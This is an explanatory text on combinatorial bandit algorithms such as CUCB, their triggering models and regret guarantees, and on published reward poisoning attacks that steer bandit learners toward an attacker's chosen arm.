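# Reward Poisoning Attacks on Combinatorial Bandit Algorithms

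## Base arms, super arms and triggering

A combinatorial bandit algorithm learns by repeated trial which set of options gives the highest reward, such as the best route through a network or the best ten products to list on a page. It starts with no knowledge of how good the options are and improves its choices from the outcomes it observes. A reward poisoning attack falsifies those outcomes so that the algorithm settles on a set the attacker chose. Whether the attack can succeed with little falsification depends on which options can appear together and which outcomes the algorithm observes.

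The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. There are m arms, and each pays a random reward between 0 and 1 with a fixed mean that the learner does not know. The learner plays one arm per round for T rounds and aims to maximize its total reward. In each round, it can try an arm it knows little about (exploration) or play the arm that looks best so far (exploitation). If it explores too little, it can get stuck on a worse arm. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise pay 0. The learner tries each once, and A happens to pay 0 while B pays 1. If it then always plays the arm with the higher average, it will play B forever, because A's average stays at 0 and B's average always stays above 0.

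Regret is the expected reward from playing the best arm in all T rounds, minus the expected reward of the arms the learner actually played. The stuck learner loses 0.1 per round, so its regret is about 100 after 1,000 rounds and about 100,000 after a million. A no-regret algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The best algorithms achieve regret proportional to ln T, which only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

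Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms reach that rate by adding a bonus to each arm's average and playing the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks as observations of it accumulate and grows slowly while it is left unplayed. In the example, A's total would eventually exceed B's, and A would get its second trial.

### From arms to super arms

A base arm is a basic option with an unknown mean outcome, and a super arm is the set or ordered list of base arms that the learner plays in a round. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, describe an advertiser who can afford to advertise on k pages of a web site and wants the k pages that together get the most visitors to click. Each pair of a page and a visitor is a base arm, with its own unknown chance of a click.

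Running an ordinary bandit algorithm with every super arm as a separate arm is impractical because there can be too many super arms. There are 10,272,278,170 ways to choose 10 items from 50, and playing each once, at one round a second, would take about 325 years. The algorithm would also waste most of the information it collects, as Chen and colleagues point out, because an outcome for one item is relevant to every other set that contains the item. Each of the 50 items belongs to about two billion of the sets.

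A combinatorial learner instead keeps one estimate per base arm. Base arm i has a random outcome Xᵢ between 0 and 1 with mean μᵢ, and the means together form the mean vector μ = (μ₁, …, μₘ). Outcomes are independent across rounds but may be correlated within a round, unless the problem is defined to exclude this. With 50 items, the learner has 50 means to estimate, and five plays of ten items each are enough to observe every item once.

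Under semi-bandit feedback, the learner plays a super arm and then sees the separate outcome of every base arm that was triggered. A reward poisoning attacker alters these outcomes. Under bandit feedback, the learner would see only the total reward, and under full information it would see the outcomes of all m base arms, including those that were not triggered.

### Rewards and oracles

Estimating means is useful only if the means determine which super arm is best, and in general they do not. Suppose two items each appeal to half of all users, and the reward is 1 if the user likes at least one of them. Both means are 0.5, but the expected reward is 0.75 if users' tastes for the two items are independent, 0.5 if the same users like both, and 1 if every user likes exactly one. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the framework to problems where the expected reward r(S, μ) depends only on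 the super arm S and the mean vector μ. Sums of outcomes always meet this condition, and more complicated rewards do too when the outcomes are independent and take only the values 0 and 1.

Even a learner that knew μ exactly would still have to search billions of super arms. The learner therefore usually handles only the estimation and leaves the search to an oracle, a solver that takes one value for each base arm and returns a super arm. *Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restates this approach. The standard algorithm, combinatorial UCB (CUCB), gives the oracle an upper confidence bound for each base arm in place of its unknown mean.

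An exact oracle returns the best super arm for the values it receives. Fast exact oracles exist for problems such as shortest paths and spanning trees. *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (Xu and Li, 2021), which studies defence against corrupted outcomes, also requires the oracle to return the best super arm that contains a given base arm.

Other problems are NP-hard and have no known efficient exact algorithm. For these, the framework uses an (α, β)-approximation oracle, which with probability at least β returns a super arm worth at least a fraction α of the best. Regret is then measured against αβ times the best possible total reward. For example, with α = 0.63 and β = 1, a learner that always collects 63% of the optimum has an approximation regret of zero.

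That convention is reasonable for measuring a learner but awkward for studying attacks, where the aim is to find out what an attacker can make a learner do when the learner can find the best super arm. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) leaves approximation regret out of its theory because an algorithm that meets only this weaker standard is not a no-regret algorithm in the ordinary sense.

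### Triggering

So far, every base arm in the chosen super arm has produced an outcome, but with a ranked list the learner may observe outcomes for only some of the items. *Cascading Bandits* (Kveton et al., 2015) turned the cascade model of such lists into a learning problem. In this model, a user reads the list from the top, clicks the first attractive item and stops. If the user clicks the third of ten items, the learner learns that the first two were unattractive and the third was attractive, but nothing about the other seven. If the user clicks nothing, it learns that all ten were unattractive.

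The user reaches position k only if every earlier item fails to attract, which happens with probability (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)…(1 − μₖ₋₁) when the items are numbered by position. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is one minus the product of (1 − μᵢ) over the whole list. That product does not depend on the order of the items, but the chance of seeing each item does. Here are three items in two orders:

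| Means, from the top | Chance the user examines 1st item | 2nd item | 3rd item | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Both lists earn the same, but the second yields 2.36 observed outcomes per round on average and the first only 1.85.

Triggering is the process that decides which base arms produce an observed outcome. In each round of the framework in *Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Wang and Chen, 2017), the learner picks a super arm, the environment draws an outcome for each of the m base arms, and the triggering process selects a subset of the base arms. The learner sees the outcomes in that subset and collects a reward that depends on the super arm, the outcomes and the triggered subset. In the cascade model, the outcomes fully determine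 the triggered subset. The framework also allows extra randomness. *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who leaves at a random point before reaching the end of the list.

Averaging a base arm's observed outcomes gives a reliable estimate of its mean only if that mean is the same whether or not the process triggers the arm. If users who read far down a list were pickier than the rest, an item usually shown near the bottom would look worse than it is, and collecting more data would not correct the error.

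The triggering probability pᵢ(S) is the probability that playing super arm S reveals the outcome of base arm i. The base arms that S can trigger are those with pᵢ(S) > 0. For a ranked list, these are normally all the items on it. The smallest positive triggering probability over all super arms and base arms is p*. If every super arm is certain to reveal the outcomes of all its base arms, p* = 1.

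In ranked lists, p* can be tiny. An item in tenth place, below nine items of mean 0.5, is observed with probability 0.5⁹, or 1 in 512, so the learner needs 512 rounds on average to observe it once. For an item in twentieth place, below nineteen such items, the probability is 1 in 524,288. The probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the list, and any guarantee that contains a factor of 1/p* weakens at the same rate.

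### Five running problems

The same five problems recur in the literature on attacks, and they differ in ways that matter later.

In the minimum spanning tree problem, the base arms are the edges of a network, and each edge has a random cost between 0 and 1. A super arm is a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects every node without forming a loop. The goal is to find the tree with the smallest expected total cost, so lower outcomes are better.

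The shortest path problem has the same random edge costs, but a super arm is a path from a fixed source to a fixed destination. The goal is again to minimize the expected sum of these costs. Paths between the same endpoints can have very different numbers of edges, whereas all spanning trees of a network have the same number.

In cascading ranking, the list problem above, the base arms are items, a super arm is an ordered list of fixed length, and the reward is 1 if the user clicks something. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives rankings of local businesses on Yelp, products in online shops, and songs and films on streaming platforms as examples.

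In probabilistic maximum coverage, the learner is an advertiser who chooses k pages. Every edge between a chosen page and a visitor yields an outcome, and the reward is the number of visitors who click at least once. A visitor with a 0.1 chance of clicking on one chosen page and a 0.2 chance on another adds 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 to the expected reward. This is less than the sum of the two chances, 0.3, because a second click from the same visitor adds no reward.

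Influence maximisation models word of mouth in a social network. The learner gives a product to at most k people, the seeds. Each newly won-over person then gets one chance to win over each neighbour, with an unknown probability for each edge. The reward is the final number of people won over. The base arms are the edges, and an edge produces an outcome only if the spread reaches the person at its start. Along a chain of edges that each succeed with probability 0.1, the spread reaches the sixth edge on average once in 100,000 attempts. Triggering was added to the general framework because of this problem. In a 2013 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues claimed that influence maximisation fitted a model without random triggering. They withdrew the claim in a later version because the edges that leave the seeds do not determine the reward by themselves.

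| Problem | Most base arms one super arm can trigger | Random triggering | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | number of nodes minus one | no | exact |
| Shortest path | edges on the longest permitted path | no | exact |
| Cascading ranking | length of the list | yes | exact: take the items with the highest values |
| Probabilistic maximum coverage | most edges that k pages can have | no | approximate, α = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 |
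| Influence maximisation | most edges that a spread from k seeds can reach | yes | approximate, α just under 0.63, β just under 1 |

The second column is easy to misread for the last two problems, because choosing a few pages or seeds can involve many base arms. An advertiser who picks three pages plays a super arm with perhaps thousands of base arms, one for each visitor to those pages. Three seeds in a well-connected network may be able to trigger nearly every edge in it.

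### Notation

The letters m, K and T follow Wang and Chen throughout. There are m base arms and T rounds, and K is the largest number of base arms that any one super arm can trigger. Other papers use the same letters for different things, and K causes the most trouble:

| Paper | Number of base arms | Largest super arm | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chen | m | K | T |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | m | K | T |
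| Kveton and colleagues | L | K | n |
| Xu and Li | K | d | T |
| Ghaffari and colleagues | K | d | T |

Chen and colleagues write n for the number of rounds and use Kᵢ for an unrelated quantity, the number of bad super arms that can trigger base arm i.

The difference in notation affects how a bound is read. Ghaffari and colleagues prove a regret bound with a corruption term proportional to KC, where C measures the total corruption. In the notation used here, that term is mC. For lists of 10 items drawn from 50, it is 50C, but a reader who took K for the length of the list would get 10C. In Xu and Li's bound, a term proportional to d²K becomes K²m, or 5,000 for the same sizes.

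## How combinatorial UCB chooses super arms, and its regret guarantees

Chen and colleagues designed CUCB as an extension of the UCB method for single arms. For every base arm i, the learner stores two numbers: the count Tᵢ of outcomes it has observed, and their average μ̂ᵢ. Round t then has four steps:

1. Compute a confidence radius for each base arm, ρᵢ = √(3 ln t / (2Tᵢ)).
2. Add the radius to the average and cut the result off at 1, since no mean can be larger: Uᵢ = min(μ̂ᵢ + ρᵢ, 1).
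3. Give the optimistic values U₁, …, Uₘ to the oracle and play the super arm it returns.
4. For each triggered base arm, raise Tᵢ by one and work the new outcome into the average. Leave all other base arms as they were.

A base arm with no observations has an infinite radius, so its optimistic value is 1. CUCB therefore needs no opening phase to observe every base arm once. Such a phase could be impossible to complete, because there may be base arms that no super arm is certain to trigger. If outcomes are costs, as in the spanning tree and shortest path problems, an optimistic value is a low one, so the learner subtracts the radius and replaces any negative result with 0.

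### One round worked out

Suppose a learner chooses two of three base arms in each round and receives the sum of their outcomes. After 99 rounds it has made 198 observations, and in round 100 its table looks like this:

| Base arm | Observations | Average | Radius | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

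The oracle returns the two base arms with the highest optimistic values, so the learner plays arms 1 and 3, although arm 2 has a much higher average than arm 3. If the averages equal the true means, this choice lowers the expected reward by 0.2.

The learner soon corrects it. If the averages stay the same, arm 3's radius shrinks with each new observation, while arm 2's grows very slowly with ln t. The learner plays arm 3 in rounds 100 to 105. In round 106, arm 2's optimistic value (0.796) exceeds arm 3's (0.791), so the learner goes back to arms 1 and 2. It will try arm 3 again later, at longer and longer intervals.

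### Why the radius has this size

The radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of s independent draws between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by δ or more with probability at most 2e^(−2sδ²). If δ is the CUCB radius for s observations, this bound is 2/t³.

The number of observations an arm has by round t is random, so the proof adds up, over every possible count, the probability that the arm's average is off by more than its radius. The total is below 2/t² for one base arm and below 2m/t² for all m of them. With three base arms, the chance of any such failure in round 100 is at most 0.0006. Over all rounds, the failure probabilities sum to at most π²m/3, so with three arms the expected number of rounds with a failure is below 10, however long the learner plays.

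### Two conditions on the reward

Accurate estimates help only if the reward depends on the means in a reasonable way. Wang and Chen use two conditions, the first of which is monotonicity, where raising the means never lowers the expected reward of any super arm.

If μᵢ ≤ μ′ᵢ for every i, then r(S, μ) ≤ r(S, μ′).

The second is smoothness weighted by triggering probability. There must be a constant B such that, for every super arm S and any two mean vectors,

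|r(S, μ) − r(S, μ′)| ≤ B · Σᵢ pᵢ(S) · |μᵢ − μ′ᵢ|,

where the triggering probabilities pᵢ(S) are those under μ. An error in the mean of a rarely triggered base arm may therefore change the reward only a little.

Cascading ranking satisfies both conditions, with B = 1. If the means in the earlier list, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all rise by 0.1, the click probability rises from 0.72 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.832, an increase of 0.112. Under the original means, the user examines the items with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.35, so the condition with B limits the increase to at most 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.35) = 0.185.

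Wang and Chen prove the general case by changing the means one at a time, from the bottom of the list up. The chance that a user reaches an item depends only on the items above it, and those still have their old means when the item's own mean changes. In the example, changing the bottom item's mean adds 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035. Changing the middle item's mean adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.035, where 0.7 is the chance that the item below it fails to attract. Changing the top item's mean adds 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042. Each increase is at most the triggering probability times the change in the mean.

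For a plain sum of outcomes, B is also 1. For influence maximisation, Wang and Chen prove the condition with B equal to the largest number of people that any one person can reach, which may be most of the network. The proof is harder because social networks have loops, so there is no bottom node to start from.

### Why the learner abandons bad super arms

Call a super arm bad if its expected reward falls short of the best, and call the shortfall its gap Δ. (With an approximation oracle, the gap is the shortfall from α times the best.) Consider a round in which every average is within its radius of the true mean, so that Uᵢ ≥ μᵢ for every base arm. If the learner plays a bad super arm S although S* is the best one, then

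r(S, U) ≥ r(S*, U) ≥ r(S*, μ) = r(S, μ) + Δ.

The first inequality holds because the oracle returned S given U, and the second follows from monotonicity. So the optimistic values overestimate the reward of S by at least Δ.

Each Uᵢ exceeds the true mean by at most 2ρᵢ, and S can trigger at most K base arms. If the learner had observed every one of them more than 6B²K² ln t / Δ² times, each 2ρᵢ would be smaller than Δ/(BK). By smoothness, the Uᵢ would then overestimate the reward of S by less than Δ, which contradicts the line above. The learner can therefore play S only while at least one base arm that S triggers has been observed at most 6B²K² ln t / Δ² times.

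When triggering is certain, every such play gives the under-observed base arm another observation. Each of the m base arms stops being under-observed after about 6B²K² ln T / Δ² observations, which limits the number of these plays. If all bad super arms have the same gap, the regret is at most about 6mB²K² ln T / Δ, plus a constant for the rounds in which some average was off by more than its radius.

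In the three-arm example, the allowance in round 100 is about 2,760 observations, though the learner needed only 29 observations of arm 3 before it first went back to arm 2. The allowance is this large because the proof has to cover the case in which all K estimates are too high by the maximum amount at the same time.

For an ordinary bandit, the theorem of Chen and colleagues gives a regret bound with a leading term of 6 ln T divided by the gap for each inferior arm. For two arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is about 830 after a million rounds, compared with a regret of 100,000 for a learner that always plays the worse arm. After 1,000 rounds the bound is about 415, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 100 in that time. Bounds of this kind describe how regret grows over long runs and are of little use for short ones.

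### Rare triggering and the factor 1/p

The counting argument needs a change when a super arm triggers some base arms only occasionally. Playing S may then yield no observation of the base arm that needs one. Chen and colleagues handled this by letting each observation cost up to 1/pᵢ plays, where pᵢ is the smallest positive probability with which any super arm triggers base arm i. Their smoothness condition had no triggering weights. It bounded the change in reward by a function of the largest change in any relevant mean. When that function is a straight line with slope γ, the leading term of their regret bound is of order

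Σᵢ γ² ln T / (pᵢ Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is the smallest gap of any bad super arm that can trigger base arm i. For the tenth-place item in the earlier example, the factor 1/pᵢ is at least 512.

Wang and Chen removed this factor without changing the algorithm. Suppose the older analysis requires an estimate of μᵢ accurate to within δ. Up to constants, that takes ln T / δ² observations, and so ln T / (pδ²) plays of a super arm that triggers base arm i with probability p. Under the weighted condition, an error of δ/p in this estimate matters no more than an error of δ in the estimated mean of a base arm that the learner always observes. The learner then needs only p² ln T / δ² observations, which take p ln T / δ² plays. For p = 1/512, this reduces the number of plays by a factor of 512², or 262,144.

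Many super arms may trigger the same base arm with different probabilities, and summing a count for each one could produce exponentially many terms. Wang and Chen group these super arms by that probability, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on. The limit on plays halves from each group to the next, so the limits for all groups add up to about twice the limit for the top group.

The resulting bound has the leading term

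Σᵢ 576 B²K ln T / Δᵢ,

and the constant 576 drops to 48 when triggering is certain. Because this expression explodes when a gap is tiny, even though playing a nearly optimal super arm costs almost nothing, they also prove a gap-free bound with leading term 12B√(mKT ln T). For lists of 10 items drawn from 50, that is about 997,000 after a million rounds, barely below the total number of clicks available. After 100 million rounds it is about 11.5 million, or 12% of the maximum.

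They also show that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/p in general. In their counterexample, each super arm can trigger only one base arm, with a fixed probability p. If the base arm is triggered, the reward is its outcome divided by p, so the expected reward is μᵢ however rarely the outcome is observed. The weighted condition holds here only with B = 1/p. For any algorithm and any T of at least 6/p, there are means for which the regret is at least √(mT/p)/170. The improvement for rankings therefore depends on items that users seldom reach also contributing little to the reward.

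Random triggering can make learning easier. Sarıtaç and Tekin (2017), in *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandit with Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, studied problems in which every super arm has a positive chance of triggering every base arm. Influence maximisation is an example if everyone in the network can reach everyone else. The learner then keeps gathering observations of all base arms whatever it plays, and its regret stays below a constant however large T becomes. They prove this even for a greedy version of CUCB with the radius set to zero.

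### Tight bounds for sums of outcomes

The simple counting argument gives a regret that grows with K². When the reward is a sum of outcomes, the true growth is proportional to K, as Kveton, Ashkan and colleagues (2014), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, proved. They analysed CombUCB1, an algorithm that Gai, Krishnamachari and Jain had proposed in 2012. It uses the same radius as CUCB but starts by observing every base arm once. With certain triggering, its regret is at most

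Σᵢ 534 K ln T / Δᵢ

plus a constant multiple of mK, where the sum leaves out the base arms of the best super arm. If all gaps equal Δ, this is of order mK ln T / Δ.

The proof reaches a tighter bound by separating two ways a bad super arm can be overestimated. Either many of its base arms are somewhat under-observed, or a few are badly under-observed. In the first case, one play supplies an observation of each of these base arms, so the proof can divide the regret of that play among them. In the second, the few estimates must be so poor that the learner needs relatively few observations to correct them. Separating these two cases at K^(2/3) base arms lowers the bound's growth from K² to K^(4/3), and an infinite series of finer cases lowers it to K.

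To show that K cannot be improved further, Kveton and colleagues constructed a network of m/K separate paths with K edges each. All edges of a path have the same outcome in every round. The edges of one path have mean 0.5 and all others have mean 0.5 − Δ/K, where higher is better. This is an ordinary bandit with m/K arms in disguise, except that every reward is K times as large. The differences the learner must detect are only Δ/K per edge, which takes on the order of (K/Δ)² ln T trials for each inferior path, and each trial costs Δ. Any algorithm with low regret on every problem of this type must eventually lose at least

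(m − K)K ln T / (4Δ).

The two bounds have the same form but very different constants. For five paths of ten edges and a gap of 0.5, the lower bound is 200 ln T and the upper bound of Kveton and colleagues is 427,200 ln T. Wang and Chen's constant of 48 reduces the upper bound to 38,400 ln T, which is still 192 times the lower bound. The gap-free upper bound is of order √(mKT ln T), and the gap-free lower bound is of order √(mKT).

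The upper and lower bounds also match only in the worst case. The lower-bound construction uses equal gaps, and Kveton and colleagues left open whether their upper bound is tight for unequal ones. For spanning trees, the factor K disappears and the regret is of order m ln T / Δ. One spanning tree can be turned into any other by exchanging edges one at a time, so the learner can compare individual edges instead of whole trees.

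### Later improvements

In a large social network, K can be in the hundreds of thousands, so later work focused on reducing this factor. The lower bound relies on edges whose outcomes always agree. If the outcomes of different base arms are independent, their estimation errors partly cancel, because K estimates are unlikely to all be too high at once. One approach, the ESCB algorithm (Efficient Sampling for Combinatorial Bandits), uses this by building a joint confidence region for all the means, but choosing a super arm over that region is NP-hard in general.

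*Batch-Size Independent Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses variance to obtain a similar gain without assuming independence. CUCB gives an item with a click probability of 0.01 the same radius as one with a click probability of 0.5 if it has observed both equally often. Yet the standard deviation of a single outcome is 0.1 for the first item and 0.5 for the second. The paper's algorithm, BCUCB-T, estimates the variance and narrows the radius accordingly. The paper pairs it with a smoothness condition that allows the reward to change faster when a mean is close to 0 or 1, where the variance is small.

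They compare the algorithms as follows:

| Algorithm | Factor that replaces K | Needs independent outcomes | Allows random triggering | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUCB | K | no | yes | efficient |
| ESCB | (log K)² | yes | no | hard |
| BC-UCB | (log K)² | no | no | efficient |
| BCUCB-T | log K or about (log K)² | no | yes | efficient |
| SESCB | none | yes | no | efficient for rewards with diminishing returns |

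BC-UCB is an earlier variance-based method for maximum coverage, and SESCB is a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues. The table slightly overstates the advantage of the variance-based methods, because their bounds contain a different smoothness constant. This constant can be as large as B√K, which cancels the gain, but for influence maximisation and rankings it is small enough that some gain remains. In simulations on several applications, the new algorithms had about 20% less regret than earlier ones.

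A large number of base arms, m, is a separate obstacle, because a shop with 100,000 products cannot wait to observe each one thousands of times. *Combinatorial Logistic Bandits* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes every base arm by d known features, such as price and rating, and assumes that a logistic curve links these features to the probability of success. An outcome for one product then gives information about all the others, and the regret no longer depends on m. Its leading term is of order d√(KT), up to logarithms, or d√T if the reward meets the variance-based smoothness condition. With 20 features and lists of 10, d√K is about 63, while √(mK), the corresponding factor for CUCB, is 1,000. However, the method relies on the assumed shape of the curve and needs more computation, which grows per round with the square of T.

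Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, went after the remaining logarithm of T in the gap-free bound. Their algorithm, CMOSS, is CUCB with a different radius,

ρᵢ = √(ln⁺(1/(δTᵢ)) / Tᵢ), with δ = m/(KT),

where ln⁺ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by 0. The bonus vanishes once a base arm has more than KT/m observations, which is its even share of all the observations the learner will ever make. CUCB's bonus for an unplayed arm keeps growing with time, and CMOSS's does not. For sums of outcomes, when the learner may choose any set of up to K base arms, the regret is of order (log K)²√(mKT).

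This improves the bound only for enormous T. For K = 10, (log K)² is about 11 with logarithms to base 2, while the factor √(ln T) that it replaces is 3.4 after 100,000 rounds. The measured gain is much larger than the difference between the bounds. In simulations of 100,000 rounds with 30 base arms, Ye and colleagues report over 50% less regret than CUCB on synthetic data and 40% less on data from Yelp. Their algorithm takes 0.067 milliseconds per round, compared with 0.057 for CUCB. For ranked lists, their bound still contains a factor 1/p*, and they define p* more strictly, as the smallest probability that the learner observes an entire list.

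Two papers from October 2026 continue this line of work. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* covers a class of monotone problems, and *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* covers learners designed for both random and adversarially chosen outcomes.

### The premise an attacker breaks

The guarantees for CUCB all rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the observed outcomes of base arm i to be independent draws from a distribution with mean μᵢ. The confidence radius depends on the number of observations and the round, not on whether the observations are genuine. If an attacker alters them, the confidence interval narrows around a wrong value as observations accumulate.

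In the three-arm example, suppose the averages in round 100 equal the true means, and an attacker then reports every outcome of arm 2 as 0 while the averages of arms 1 and 3 stay at 0.6 and 0.3. By round 1,000, the learner has played arm 2 about 130 more times. The arm's average has fallen to 0.19 and its optimistic value to 0.41, although its true mean is still 0.5. Without the attack, the chance of an average this far from the true mean in that round would be at most 2 in a million.

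The proof now fails at its second inequality, r(S*, U) ≥ r(S*, μ), because the optimistic value of a base arm in the best super arm is below its true mean. The learner plays the best pair too rarely to correct this error, and any outcomes it does collect from arm 2 are also false. In about 770 of the 900 rounds, it plays arms 1 and 3 and loses 0.2 each time.

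## Reward poisoning and how it defeats ordinary bandit learners

Research on reward poisoning began with ordinary multi-armed bandits. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, set out the standard threat model, which puts the attacker between the environment and the learner. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. The environment produces the true outcome.
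3. The attacker sees the choice and the true outcome, and may change the outcome.
4. The learner receives the possibly false outcome and updates its estimates, unaware of any change.

The attacker does not know the arms' means in advance but can estimate them from the true outcomes. Jun and colleagues have in mind large recommendation systems in which separate modules choose an item, record the response and update the learner, so someone could tamper with the data in transit. Attackers who must decide on their changes before the learner chooses are weaker, and some algorithms withstand them. In the combinatorial version, the attacker sees the super arm and the outcomes of all triggered base arms and may change any of these outcomes.

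The attacker wants the learner to play a target arm in all but a sublinear number of rounds, at a sublinear cost. A quantity is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the total number of rounds T, as ln T and √T do. As T grows, the share of rounds without the target and the average cost per round both shrink towards zero.

Attack cost has two common measures. The first is the number of altered outcomes, which suits forged clicks or reviews. The second, which Jun and colleagues use, is the total size of the changes. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, no change is larger than 1, so the total size never exceeds the number of altered outcomes.

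### A two-arm example

Suppose arm A has mean 0.7, arm B has mean 0.4, and the attacker wants the learner to play B. The attacker reports an outcome of 0 whenever the learner plays A and leaves B's outcomes unchanged.

Suppose the learner uses UCB with the same confidence radius as CUCB. A's average is 0, so its optimistic value after N plays is just the radius, √(3 ln t / (2N)). B's optimistic value is at least about 0.4. The learner therefore plays A only while the radius is at least 0.4, which limits N to about 3 ln T / (2 × 0.16).

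| Rounds | Plays of A, at most about | Summed size of changes | Expected reward the learner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 45 | 280 |
| 100,000 | 108 | 76 | 30,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 151 | 106 | 3,000,000 |

The number of altered outcomes depends on A's reward distribution. If A's reward is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, the attacker can leave the zeros alone and alters about 76 outcomes in 100,000 rounds. If the reward is always 0.7, the attacker has to alter all 108 outcomes, though the changes still add up to about 76.

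The attacker could instead make B look better by adding a little over 0.3 to each of its outcomes. But a successful attack makes the learner play B in nearly every round, so these additions would total about 30,000 over 100,000 rounds. Jun and colleagues point out that the total change needed to promote the target this way always grows linearly with the number of rounds, and their attacks only lower the outcomes of the other arms.

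### Attacks designed for a particular learner

In the example, 0 is the lowest outcome the attacker can report. Jun and colleagues allow changes of any size, so their attacker must decide how far to lower a rival's outcome without knowing the true means. Whenever the learner plays a rival, the attacker lowers that outcome just enough to keep the rival's observed average below the target's by a margin that covers the possible error in the target's average.

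They apply this first to ε-greedy, a learner that plays a random arm with a small probability and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average. The probability usually falls in proportion to 1/t, so random exploration leads to on the order of ln T plays of each arm. The attacker cannot prevent these plays but can ensure that the target has the highest average in all other rounds. For large T, the total change to the rewards is of order ln T times the sum of the gaps between each better arm's mean and the target's. In a simulation with a gap of 0.1, the learner played the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

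Against UCB, the attacker keeps each rival's average an extra distance Δ₀ below the target's. The learner then plays each rival at most 2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀² times, where σ measures the noise in the outcomes and is at most 0.5 for outcomes between 0 and 1. In a simulation of 10 million rounds, the learner played the target 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it.

A larger Δ₀ means fewer plays of the rivals but bigger changes. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, works out the best trade-off. The UCB version in both papers has the radius 3σ√(ln t / N). If the learner is to stop playing a rival after N plays, the rival's average must be at least 3σ√(ln T / N) below the target's, which takes changes totalling about

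N × gap + 3σ√(N ln T).

This total increases with N, so an attacker who knows T can minimize it by making one very large change the first time the learner plays the rival. Zuo's attack also works when T is unknown, because the margin grows by 10% with each further play of the rival. The learner then plays each rival only about ln ln T times. Ignoring factors of ln ln T, the total change to the rewards is of order mσ√ln T plus the sum of the gaps.

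Zuo also proves that a successful attack on UCB with two arms must change the rewards by a total of at least the order of the gap plus σ√ln T, so this attack is close to optimal. For ε-greedy, the minimum total is of order ln T times the gap. Over long runs, attacking UCB requires less total change because UCB stops exploring an arm that looks bad enough, whereas ε-greedy keeps trying every arm at random. An expanded version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, adds an attack on Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm at random and plays the arm with the highest draw.

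The attacker can keep the total change to order √ln T only if outcomes have no lower limit. In the two-arm example with T = 100,000 and σ = 0.5, the single change would have to lower A's outcome to about −4.7. If reported outcomes can't be lower than 0, the learner keeps trying A until its confidence radius has shrunk to about 0.4, and the number of times it plays A grows with ln T.

### Learners the attacker does not know

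*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) shows that an attack can succeed even if the attacker does not know which algorithm the learner uses. The attacker keeps its own average of each arm's true rewards. Each time the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts from the reward the estimated gap between that arm and the target, plus a confidence radius for each of the two estimates. With high probability, every other arm's mean then appears lower than the target's.

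A learner with regret of order ln T plays inferior arms only about ln T times, and in the falsified problem every arm except the attacker's target is inferior. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner plays one of these other arms, so the total change is also of order ln T. The attack therefore works against any algorithm with this regret guarantee. In simulations, this general attack required slightly more total change to the rewards than the attack by Jun and colleagues against ε-greedy, and much more against UCB.

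Liu and Shroff also consider a learner that collects outcomes during the day and updates at night, which lets the attacker alter the whole batch at once. In 1,000 trials with five arms and batches of 1,000 rounds, every attack promoted the worst arm. Measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, the changes were less than 10% of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

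These learners all assume that each arm's outcomes come from a fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit algorithms drop this assumption and keep their regret sublinear for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove that this guarantee does not protect them from reward poisoning. The attacker needs to know only the learner's regret rate, T^α with α at least 1/2.

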